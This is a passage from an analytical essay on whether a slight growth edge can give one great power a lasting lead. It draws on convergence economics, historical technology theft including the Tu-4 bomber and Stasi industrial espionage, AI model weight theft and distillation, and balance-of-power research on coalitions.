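The second version of Benhabib and Spiegel's model is more worrying for a follower, which can fall behind for good. If d is smaller than a, the follower cannot copy fast enough to offset the leader's edge, and the leader's relative lead grows without limit. They tested this on 84 countries, using total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries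 below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

Runaway leads do occur, but only over countries that could hardly have challenged the leader. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. A great power with universities and an arms industry is far above it.

An edge that grows with the lead could also remove the ceiling. If the yearly edge is a + k·x, where k measures how strongly being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, the equation becomes dx/dt = a + (k − d)·x. If k is smaller than d, the ceiling rises to a/(d − k). If k is larger, the lead accelerates. With a = 0.005, d = 0.02 and k = 0.03, the leader is 2.4 times as large as its rival after a century and ten times as large after about 170 years. Growth rates persist poorly, which suggests that k has not usually exceeded d in ordinary economies.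 AI might be different, and RAND's simulation of AI leads includes a parameter for diffusion.

The spread of technology limits a lead only in things that rivals can copy, and they cannot copy immigrants or births. A leader whose half-point growth advantage comes from a faster-growing population could therefore keep pulling ahead even as its technology spreads freely. On Beckley's index, though, such a lead counts for less than an equal lead that comes from higher output per person.

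### How fast countries converge

The usual estimate is that a country that is behind closes 2 percent of the gap each year, which would halve the gap in 35 years. The economist Robert Barro's *Convergence and Modernization Revisited* (2012) calls this rate an "iron law" and estimates it at 1.7 percent for 80 countries since the 1960s and 2.4 percent for 34 countries with data back to the late nineteenth century. A later version, *Convergence and Modernization* (2014), puts the long-run figure at 2.6 percent. The World Bank's *Global Productivity* (2021) reports that most studies find between 1 and 3 percent.

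Barro estimates this rate after allowing for differences in countries' long-run characteristics, such as schooling and the quality of government. Each country approaches the income that its own characteristics can support, which may be far below the leader's, so a poor country with a terrible government may not catch up at all.

Without that condition, poor countries fell behind for most of modern history. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) cites Pritchett's finding that the ratio of incomes between the richest and poorest countries grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. It finds that incomes diverged by 0.5 percent a year in the decade from 1985, then converged by 0.7 percent a year in the decade from 2005. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) also finds that the trend reversed in the 1990s. The average American was 17 times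 as rich as the average Indian in 1950, almost 30 times in 1990 and nine times in 2017.

The new convergence is slow. Patel and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.425 percent a year since 2000. At that rate, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half its income gap. Part of the change comes from slower growth in the richest countries. In Carlos Mendez's tutorial *Converging to Convergence*, which reworks the data of Kremer and colleagues, growth in the richest quarter of countries fell from 1.8 percent a year in the decade from 1985 to 0.3 percent in the decade from 2007, which began with the financial crisis. Growth in the poorest quarter rose from 0.5 to 3.0 percent.

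| Diffusion per year | Ceiling on the lead | Lead after 100 years | Edge needed for a tenfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.65 | Any |
| 0.425 percent (Patel and colleagues) | 3.24 | 1.50 | 1.0 percent |
| 0.7 percent (Kremer and colleagues) | 2.04 | 1.43 | 1.6 percent |
| 2 percent (Barro) | 1.28 | 1.24 | 4.6 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.11 | 1.10 | 11.5 percent |

(The table assumes an edge of half a percent, except in the last column.)

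The choice of row matters because at the two lowest rates, diffusion barely reduces the lead within the claim's century. The conditional rate is the better guide to d, because d in the formula measures diffusion alone. The two lowest rates describe all countries together and mix diffusion with everything else that makes rich countries grow. If rich countries have better institutions, and so a larger a, the observed rate of catching up is roughly d minus the effect of that advantage.

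Barro's 2 percent still doesn't measure diffusion alone, because poor countries also catch up by accumulating roads, factories and machines. Battisti, di Vaio and Zeira (2014), in *Convergence and Divergence in Growth Regressions*, find that a country's output approaches the level its own productivity allows at close to 2 percent a year, while its productivity may drift away from the world frontier. If so, much of Barro's 2 percent comes from investment catching up with technology that the country already has, and the true d could be lower for many countries.

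Two percent is still a reasonable value of d for a great power's rivals, because the evidence for countries like them is better. Patel and colleagues cite earlier estimates of about 2 percent a year among advanced economies, and similar rates among economies open to trade. They also find that middle-income countries have grown faster than both rich and poor ones since the 1980s, which fits the idea that copying is hardest for countries that are very far behind.

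Institutions can spread too. Kremer and colleagues could compare 20 measures of such things as policy, governance and schooling between 1985 and 2015. Countries had become significantly more alike on 17 of them, mostly by moving towards what is typical of rich countries. In the formula, this means that a itself shrinks. Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Converging to Converge?*, object that the apparent change in convergence comes from failing to control for unobserved, permanent differences between countries. Kremer and colleagues reply that such controls absorb exactly the variation that a study of convergence should explain. They also do not rule out that the past 25 years are a temporary exception.

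Convergence of this kind does not guarantee that a challenger overtakes the leader, a point Beckley relies on in *Unrivaled* (2018). According to Christopher Layne's summary in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, Beckley argues that convergence is conditional and that the United States has by far the best geography, institutions and demography for growth. The United States could therefore stay ahead for many decades, but a country can stay ahead indefinitely without widening its lead.

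### The capacity to adopt

The speed of diffusion varies widely between technologies and between countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) traced 15 technologies across 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) separated the date a technology arrives from how widely people then use it. A country can have its first tractor in 1920, for example, and still plough mostly with oxen in 1970. They found that over two centuries, poor countries came to receive new technologies almost as early as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened.

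Technology spreads slowly partly because some of it does not suit the countries that borrow it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on seeds, which companies breed to resist the pests found in rich countries. The mismatch with pests elsewhere may explain up to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far a military has to reorganise itself. The aircraft carrier required a lot of money and extensive reorganisation. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier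 into a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

The aircraft carrier has spread slowly. More than a century after its invention, only the United States has more than a few large ones. Yet the country that invented it did not keep its lead, because two rivals were making better use of carriers within about 20 years. A country that cannot afford to copy a weapon can still counter it, as the Soviet Union did when it built submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against carriers.

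Horowitz adds that technology with commercial uses generally spreads faster than technology from purely military research. Military AI would spread quickly if armies can adapt civilian systems, and more slowly if the important uses are specifically military or most countries cannot afford the computing power.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its manufacturing, helped by a broad supply of trained engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States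 used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook it.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and population and natural resources also helped the United States. But if Ding is right, inventing something first gives a country little lasting advantage, while adopting inventions quickly, whoever made them, can give it an edge for decades, because a system of engineering schools takes much longer to copy than a machine. This is probably the best case for a lasting half point, though the ceiling would still apply, since rivals can build engineering schools too.

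### Are technologies races?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that being first to a technology usually doesn't let a country dominate others. His examples are electricity, cars and computers. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but their country did not come to rule the others, and today every developed country has all three technologies. Countries that were not first have built leading industries, such as Japan in cars and Taiwan in chips.

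This is largely right as an argument against permanent leads, and the a/d formula shows why. If a new technology suddenly makes one country twice as productive as its rival and diffusion removes 2 percent of the gap each year, the lead falls from 100 percent to 41 percent after 35 years and 19 percent after 70.

Alexander goes too far in saying that these technologies left the overall balance of power unchanged. According to Ding, the United States overtook Britain partly because it was better at using the technologies of the time. The observation that all developed countries have electricity is also nearly circular, since a country without it would not count as developed. Many countries waited generations for technologies that the leaders already had, and were at a serious disadvantage in the meantime.

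Alexander allows for two exceptions. One is nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or does not, whereas a rival without the best stealth bomber has a slightly worse one. The best test available of such a lead is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which contributed to Japan's surrender but did not let the United States impose its will on the Soviet Union. The other exception is an AI that improves itself so quickly that a lead of six months becomes a lead of centuries overnight. In the formula, that would be an edge that grows with the lead much faster than diffusion can shrink it.

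A more ordinary exception is a badly timed war. Alexander concedes that a new technology might decide who wins. The losing country may not get the 35 years it needs to close half the gap. Otherwise, Alexander writes, "you can just steal the tech and catch up", though this is much easier with some technologies than with others.

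## Espionage and the copying of secret technology

Trade, journals and migration spread little of what a leading power most wants to keep from an adversary, such as its weapon designs, but a rival can try to steal these secrets. How much theft shrinks the lead depends on how much of a technology spies can take and how long the rival then needs to make it work.

### Why copying is cheaper than inventing

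The first people to develop a technology do not know whether it will work, and they spend much of their time and money on approaches that fail. A follower knows at least that it can be done. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Within a week the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account that explained in general terms which methods of making the explosive material had worked. The Soviet government printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Spies can also provide details of the approaches that failed, and sometimes the design itself.

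Copying is still expensive. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing it and took about 70 percent as long. In one case out of seven, imitation cost at least as much as development.

Spies can take documents, samples and computer code, but tacit knowledge is much harder to take because it exists only in people and organisations. The sociologist Harry Collins showed its importance in the early 1970s by following British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. The design had been published, but every laboratory that got the laser to work had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

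### British textile machinery

To keep technical knowledge at home, Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1719 and banned the export of textile machinery from the 1770s. It lifted the emigration restrictions in 1824 and the export ban in 1843. The historian David Jeremy concluded in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that these laws stopped neither workers nor machines from leaving.

Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. In the late 1780s Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, bought spinning machines built on Arkwright's pattern, but nobody there could make them work properly. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in the mill of one of Arkwright's partners, left England in 1789 without any drawings and came to Rhode Island. By the end of 1790 Brown had a working mill, 19 years after Arkwright's.

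Any estimate of how many years Slater saved the United States is guesswork, because another skilled worker might have emigrated soon afterwards. But the machines were of little use to Brown until he had someone who knew how to run them, and with Slater the work took less than a year.

### The atomic bomb and the B-29

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it saved one or two years, which means the Soviet Union would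 have been five or six years behind without spies, instead of four.

The saving was limited because the design was only part of the problem. Holloway argues that the main constraint was uranium, which the Soviet Union had to find, mine and turn into plutonium in reactors it had yet to build. Its physicists also repeated many of the American calculations and measurements, in case the stolen ones were wrong or planted.

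The British bomb project shows how much depended on effort and materials. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and came home with tacit knowledge that no Soviet physicist had, but Britain decided to build a bomb only in 1947, spent far less than the Soviet Union, and did not test one until October 1952.

In 1944, three B-29s, the type of American bomber that later dropped the atomic bombs, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan, and the Soviet government kept them. Stalin ordered an exact copy in June 1945, and the Tu-4 first flew in May 1947. Even with a complete aircraft to copy, Soviet engineers had a great deal to work out. For example, American manufacturers used sheet metal in fractions of an inch, which Soviet mills did not produce, so the engineers had to choose a new thickness for many parts.

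The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, took about 23 months from order to first flight, while the B-29 had taken about 32 months from the American government's request for designs. The copy took almost three quarters as long as the original, close to the average that Mansfield and colleagues found for commercial products. Copying probably saved more than nine months, because the Soviet designer Andrei Tupolev had been working on a similar bomber since 1943 and could not get suitable electronics for it.

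The B-29 was becoming obsolete by the time its Soviet copy, the Tu-4, entered service in 1949. An American jet bomber, the B-47, had already flown, and Soviet-built MiG-15 jets soon made it too dangerous for B-29s to bomb by day over Korea. Still, the Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union a way to carry its atomic bombs, and the Soviet aircraft industry learned a lot from building it.

### What East Germany gained

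Single cases do not show what theft is worth to a whole economy. East Germany provides the best evidence, because the records of its secret police, the Stasi, survived. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used these records to estimate how much stolen information narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany.

An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data in detail. The Stasi's catalogue lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has a date, a source and keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign the information to 16 industries. About two thirds of the items they could assign concerned computers and electronics.

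They then compared total factor productivity in each industry on both sides of the border. The gap narrowed more, or widened less, in industries that had received more stolen information relative to their size over the previous three years. After allowing for patents, the size of the initial gap and lasting differences between industries, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information narrowed the gap by about 7 percent over the next three years. Glitz and Meyersson also checked whether the same information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received it. It generally did not, so the result is unlikely to reflect something peculiar to the West German industries that the Stasi targeted.

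According to the published version, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. West German productivity was almost three times East German productivity in 1989, so espionage reduced the ratio from about 3.3 to 2.9. Spread over two decades, that is about 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year, more than the half point in the claim. The estimate in the 2017 version was less than half as large, about 0.3 points a year, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even an effect of that size would noticeably reduce the largest lead that diffusion allows.

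Most of the gain came from the 2.8 percent of assessed items that Stasi evaluators graded "very valuable". Theft helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because engineers there could understand what they received.

But industries that received more stolen information also applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 version, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information reduced patent applications over the next three years by about half the East German average. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, especially in a planned economy. Still, the historian Kristie Macrakis had similarly concluded from the Stasi's files that East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more resources into stealing technology. In Glitz and Meyersson's simulation, East Germany would have been less productive without spying, but additional domestic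 research would have made up about a quarter of the loss.

East Germany's electronics industry received more stolen information than any other, but it still fell further behind West Germany's. West German productivity in electronics rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and without espionage it would have reached 6.6 times. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes Meyersson as saying that industrial espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader." In 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants delivered the technology. East Germany presented a prototype that year but never managed mass production, which Toshiba had begun in 1986.

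The crowding out of research may have done less lasting damage than the patent figures suggest. Hünermund and Hipp (2024) traced more than 25,000 East German inventors after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Those in fields where espionage had given access to Western knowledge were more likely to go on inventing in reunified Germany. These inventors had kept up with their subjects, even though they may have filed fewer patents under the old system.

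### Are modern weapons too complex to copy?

Most of these cases are old, and copying may have become harder since. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that at least advanced weapons have become harder to copy. In their view, imitation gives a follower an advantage only if the follower already has the industry and skills to use foreign designs and the knowledge behind those designs spreads easily. Both conditions held for the great powers around 1900, but the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined them.

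A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Tolerances have become so fine that, on an early American stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could make the whole aircraft visible to radar. Thousands of engineers each know a small part of such a system, and much of what they know comes from testing and repair. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A defector can therefore supply only a fraction of what the engineers know.

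Even a country that developed a secret technology can lose the ability to reproduce it, so a rival with stolen documents will struggle too. The best evidence comes from the United States, which stopped making a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank and later found that it could not make more. It had kept few records, and most of the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

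Another of their examples is less clear-cut. An American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to make them, which delayed the copy by some years. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company illegally sold the Soviet Union the machine tools and controls it needed, and later Soviet submarines were quieter.

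Gilli and Gilli's main comparison is between two rising powers, Germany and China. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships, yet it matched the new type within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45 percent of British ones. China started work on a stealth fighter in the 1990s, with far more money, foreign investment and stolen data than Germany had. Two decades later its J-20 was, in their judgement, still inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service in 2005.

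The political scientist Robert Farley replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required new research. Precision-guided weapons would be a fairer modern comparison because they also combine existing parts, and China has mastered them much better than stealth.

Later events support Farley on this point. In May 2025, according to American officials, Pakistani pilots in Chinese J-10 fighters shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales with Chinese long-range missiles. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a study from a non-profit that does research for the American government, also attributes most of China's military capabilities to a strategy of absorbing inventions from elsewhere, including through purchases, reverse engineering, theft and the use of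 civilian industry. If so, copying has worked well overall, though slowly for the hardest systems.

### China's jet engines

Jet engines are a good test of the argument because they depend on the kind of knowledge that Gilli and Gilli consider hard to steal. The blades in a fighter engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Measuring a stolen blade does not reveal how to cast thousands without flaws.

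Jet engines used to be quick to copy. Britain sold the Soviet Union a batch of Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines in 1946 and 1947, and by 1948 Soviet factories were producing a copy for the MiG-15. China had a much harder time with the WS-10, which it began developing in the 1980s for fighters of the same generation as the American F-15. From 1992 it could study complete Russian engines of similar performance in the Su-27 fighters it bought. Yet its air force received fighters with the WS-10 in numbers only around 2010, more than 30 years after the F-15 entered service, and the early engines were unreliable.

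In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, April 2019), the Gillis still listed engines among the technologies in which China lagged. They pointed out that even a 0.1 percent failure rate is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, because the pilot has no backup engine.

China has since passed that test. By about 2020 it was fitting the WS-10 to new J-10s, which have one engine, and the J-10s that Pakistan flew in 2025 also use it. In 2021 China displayed J-20s with Chinese engines in place of Russian ones. In 2023 a J-20 flew with the WS-15, a more powerful engine that China designed for it, and reports from 2025 suggested that production aircraft were starting to receive the WS-15. If so, China is about 20 years behind the United States on engines of the F-22's generation, compared with more than 30 years on the previous generation. The United States has meanwhile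 tested a newer type that adjusts its airflow in flight.

The lag is larger in civil aviation, where engines have to run cheaply for many thousands of hours. In 2025 China's C919 airliner still relied on engines from an American-French company, and the US government suspended exports of them for several weeks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how long Chinese military engines last between overhauls.

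Gilli and Gilli were right that copying a modern engine takes decades, even with samples and spies. But China could still fly its fighters in the meantime because Russia sold it engines. A leader can benefit from a secret only if it keeps the secret from its rival and stops others from selling the rival a substitute.

### Copying AI models

An AI model is much easier to copy than an engine. Training a model mostly produces a set of files containing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who obtains these files can run the model, with all its abilities, given suitable chips and competent engineers. Glitz and Meyersson recount what may be the closest historical parallel. In the sixth century two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire, which could then produce its own silk, ending China's monopoly.

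Governments and companies treat the theft of AI model weights as a serious danger. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that AI companies could not yet protect their models against the most capable states. But a stolen model soon becomes outdated, and the thief does not get the data, the results of failed experiments or the experience that its developer will use to train the next one.

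A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks one model questions and trains another on the answers. The technique is common and mostly legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, uses "adversarial" for unauthorized, large-scale distillation of American models by a foreign adversary's companies.

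In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a test of distillation that used its own model R1 as the teacher. It took two copies of the same mid-sized model and trained one by trial and error and the other on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model trained by trial and error scored 47 percent, the distilled model 72.6 percent, and R1 itself 79.8 percent. Distillation brought the smaller model most of the way to R1's score at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek concluded that going further would still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

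It is harder to establish how much Chinese companies gain by distilling American models. CNAS reports that Anthropic found three of them had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. An outside researcher estimates that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, whereas one important stage of R1's training used only about 6.4 billion. The volume suggests that the companies found the data useful, but measuring the benefit would require training the same Chinese model with and without the data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to go to this trouble without some benefit. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show whether they gain weeks or a year.

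In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. That month, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill against the practice. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), said in a joint advisory that distillation was the core of the development strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge as groundless and called distillation common practice, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. By mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer of open models on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

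American AI companies' own defences seem to have had more effect than the government's measures. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. New American restrictions on overseas computing could push the release into 2027. The report relies on anonymous sources. Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, which it says performs as well as models about three times as large. Distillation continues, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. So far, the crackdown appears to have delayed Chinese companies by months.

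Even perfect secrecy would not protect a lead in AI for long. According to *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework written for RAND, the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated it, because chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, until enforcement may no longer be able to keep up. Export controls and similar measures delay its spread by raising the cost, but they may not contain it permanently. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences and to control the other things someone would need to cause harm with an AI capability.

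The framework is about untrustworthy actors gaining dangerous capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to a rival power. If the cost of reproducing a capability halves every year, a rival that can afford only a tenth of the original cost has to wait 3.3 years. Controls that double the rival's costs add a year to the wait, and theft that halves them shortens it by a year. How much a year matters depends on how fast AI is progressing.

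### Overtaking the leader

Spies can take only what already exists, so theft alone brings a follower at most to where the leader stood at the time of the theft. Some countries have overtaken those they copied by adding work of their own. The MiG-15 had a copied British engine, but its designers combined it with swept wings, and in Korea it outclassed the Meteor, the British-built jet that Australian pilots flew. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a second atomic bomb, of its own design, which was lighter than its copy of the American bomb and almost twice as powerful. American manufacturers started with British textile machines, but the United States used machine tools and methods of its own when it overtook Britain as an industrial power, about a century after Slater's arrival.

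A follower that relies on stolen material alone may build a technology first and still gain little from it. Soviet spies collected documents on Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, while Tupolev was developing a rival, the Tu-144. How much the designers used is disputed. The Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, two months before Concorde. It carried passengers on only 55 scheduled flights before Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978, whereas Concorde stayed in service until 2003.

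If a leader hopes to keep its edge for a century, a rival that is always a few years behind is nearly as great an obstacle as an equal. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by testing its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

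## Coalitions against the leading power

Rivals that cannot match the leader alone may be able to match it together, long before they catch up by copying it. The claim depends on this not happening (premise 4). Political scientists used to consider that premise plainly wrong, because European states had repeatedly allied against whichever of them became too strong. Research on other parts of the world has since made the premise look more plausible.

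### Balancing and its alternatives

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the modern version of balance-of-power theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states from one another, so each has to see to its own survival. If one state becomes strong enough to conquer the rest, the others have a reason to resist it even if they have nothing else in common. They can resist by arming or by forming alliances, both of which political scientists call balancing. Waltz expected balancing wherever states want to survive and have no common ruler. In his words, "success leads to failure," because a great power that gathers too much strength provokes opposition.

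In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory by arguing that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of the threat a state poses. The threat also depends on how close the state is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how aggressive it seems. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War, although the American alliance produced at least three times as much as the Soviet bloc. They feared the Soviet army more, and it was nearer. If Walt is right, a leading state whose economy grows half a percent faster every year might never face a coalition if it leaves its neighbours alone.

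States can also join the stronger side (bandwagoning). Some do it out of fear, but Randall Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, stressed that others do it for a share of the spoils. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly won. Or states can leave others to resist the stronger side (buck-passing). This is tempting because a state that stays out is as safe as one that fought if the others win, but they lose if too many states stay out.

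### How large a coalition has to be

If a country with 25 percent of world output grows half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world, its share rises to about 35 percent in a century. The other countries then have 65 percent, so they can match the leader by pooling about 55 percent of their resources (35 divided by 65).

Suppose ten equal states share everything the leader does not have, and each decides independently whether to join a coalition against it.

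| Years | Leader's share | Fraction the others must pool | States needed out of ten | Chance of enough joining if each is 50 percent likely to | Chance if each is 80 percent likely to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 percent | 33 percent | 4 | 83 percent | over 99 percent |
| 50 | 30 percent | 43 percent | 5 | 62 percent | 99 percent |
| 100 | 35 percent | 55 percent | 6 | 38 percent | 97 percent |
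| 140 | 40 percent | 67 percent | 7 | 17 percent | 88 percent |
| 220 | 50 percent | 100 percent | 10 | 0.1 percent | 11 percent |

If states are as likely to stay out as to join, an extra half a percent of growth a year for a century turns a coalition that would probably succeed into one that would probably fail. The extra growth hardly matters if most states are willing to join. In reality, states watch one another, and a coalition attracts members when it looks likely to win and loses them when it looks weak. This makes both success and failure more extreme than in the table.

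Bandwagoning (joining the leader) weakens a coalition more than buck-passing (leaving others to oppose the leader). If the leader has 35 percent of world output and a state with 10 percent stays neutral, the remaining opponents have 55 percent and must pool 64 percent of their output to match the leader. If that state joins the leader instead, they must match 45 percent of world output, which takes 82 percent of their own.

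Allies also tend to waste resources because they have separate commands and different aims. If their pooled resources are only 70 percent as effective as the leader's, they need to pool almost 80 percent to match the leader. But they may not need to match it if they only want to defend themselves.

### Coalitions on land and at sea

Jack Levy and William Thompson tested the theory on European history in *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005). They measured the strongest power's share of the great powers' total military strength on land, and checked whether the others had formed alliances against it. The others strongly tended to ally against the leader, but only when its share was about a third or more.

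A leader that started with 25 percent and gained half a percent a year would pass that threshold after about 80 years. The comparison is loose, since Levy and Thompson measured armies within Europe and the 25 percent refers to world output. Still, a slowly growing leader might avoid a coalition for most of the century and then face one just as its lead was becoming dangerous.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, ran a similar test on the leading naval powers and got nearly the opposite result. As sea power became more concentrated in one country, coalitions against it became rarer and smaller. Other great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A large navy cannot occupy Paris or Vienna, so it threatens France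 and Austria less than a large army next door.

There are exceptions. Between 1778 and 1780 France, Spain and the Netherlands all entered the American War of Independence against Britain, the strongest naval power, which lost thirteen colonies. But in general the finding supports the claim, because a rich maritime country could build up its lead for a long time without uniting the world against it. The finding gives less support to the final step, from a lead to dominance, because such a country avoids a coalition partly by not trying to conquer other great powers. If it set out to crush them, they would have the same reason to combine as the neighbours of a land power.

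### Older state systems

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe, so it cannot show that the theory holds elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore collects eight case studies of other state systems, including Assyria and its neighbours from 900 BC, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

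*The Balance of Power in World History* counts an action as balancing only if a state meant it to stop a potential hegemon, a power that might come to control the others' foreign policy. An alliance with the strongest state against a local enemy does not count. The book examines both how states behaved and whether a balance survived. In its cases, the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". A 2008 blog review, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History*, reports the book's finding that balancing played its expected role only about half of the time.

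Kaufman and his co-editors discuss several reasons why balancing fails. The obvious ones are that states leave the job to others (buck-passing) or side with the stronger power (bandwagoning). States also misjudge which power is the main threat, and by helping to bring down one hegemon they may clear the way for the next. They could copy the reforms that made the leader strong, but those reforms usually hurt powerful groups at home. An empire can also use the gains from conquest to fund further conquest if it governs its new provinces well.

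New powers arriving from outside often helped to preserve a balance of power. Russia and later the United States, both at the edge of the European system, joined coalitions against the strongest power at its centre. A system that already covers the whole world has no outside powers left to join.

The eight cases are not a random sample, and some of these systems are famous because an empire conquered them, but a few clear failures are enough to disprove a universal law. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon summarises a review of four books on balance-of-power theory and concludes that its stronger versions do not survive the evidence. A weaker version might survive, in which states often balance against the leading power but are not guaranteed to succeed.

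Premise 4 is therefore true quite often. But the successful empires did not become dominant through slightly faster growth at home, as the Chinese case illustrates.

### Qin and Napoleonic France

The state of Qin completed its conquest of China in 221 BC. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui (2004) asks why conquest succeeded there but not in Europe, where Napoleon came close and failed. For about three centuries, the Chinese system had worked much as Waltz would expect. Five states in turn tried to dominate it, and each fell back because of hostile alliances, exhaustion or both.

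Qin was a weak state until it began reforms in 356 BC. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for merit, gave land to the male population and taxed it heavily, and introduced universal conscription. Between 656 and 357 BC it started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. From 356 to 221 BC it started 51 of 95 such wars, and won 47 of them.

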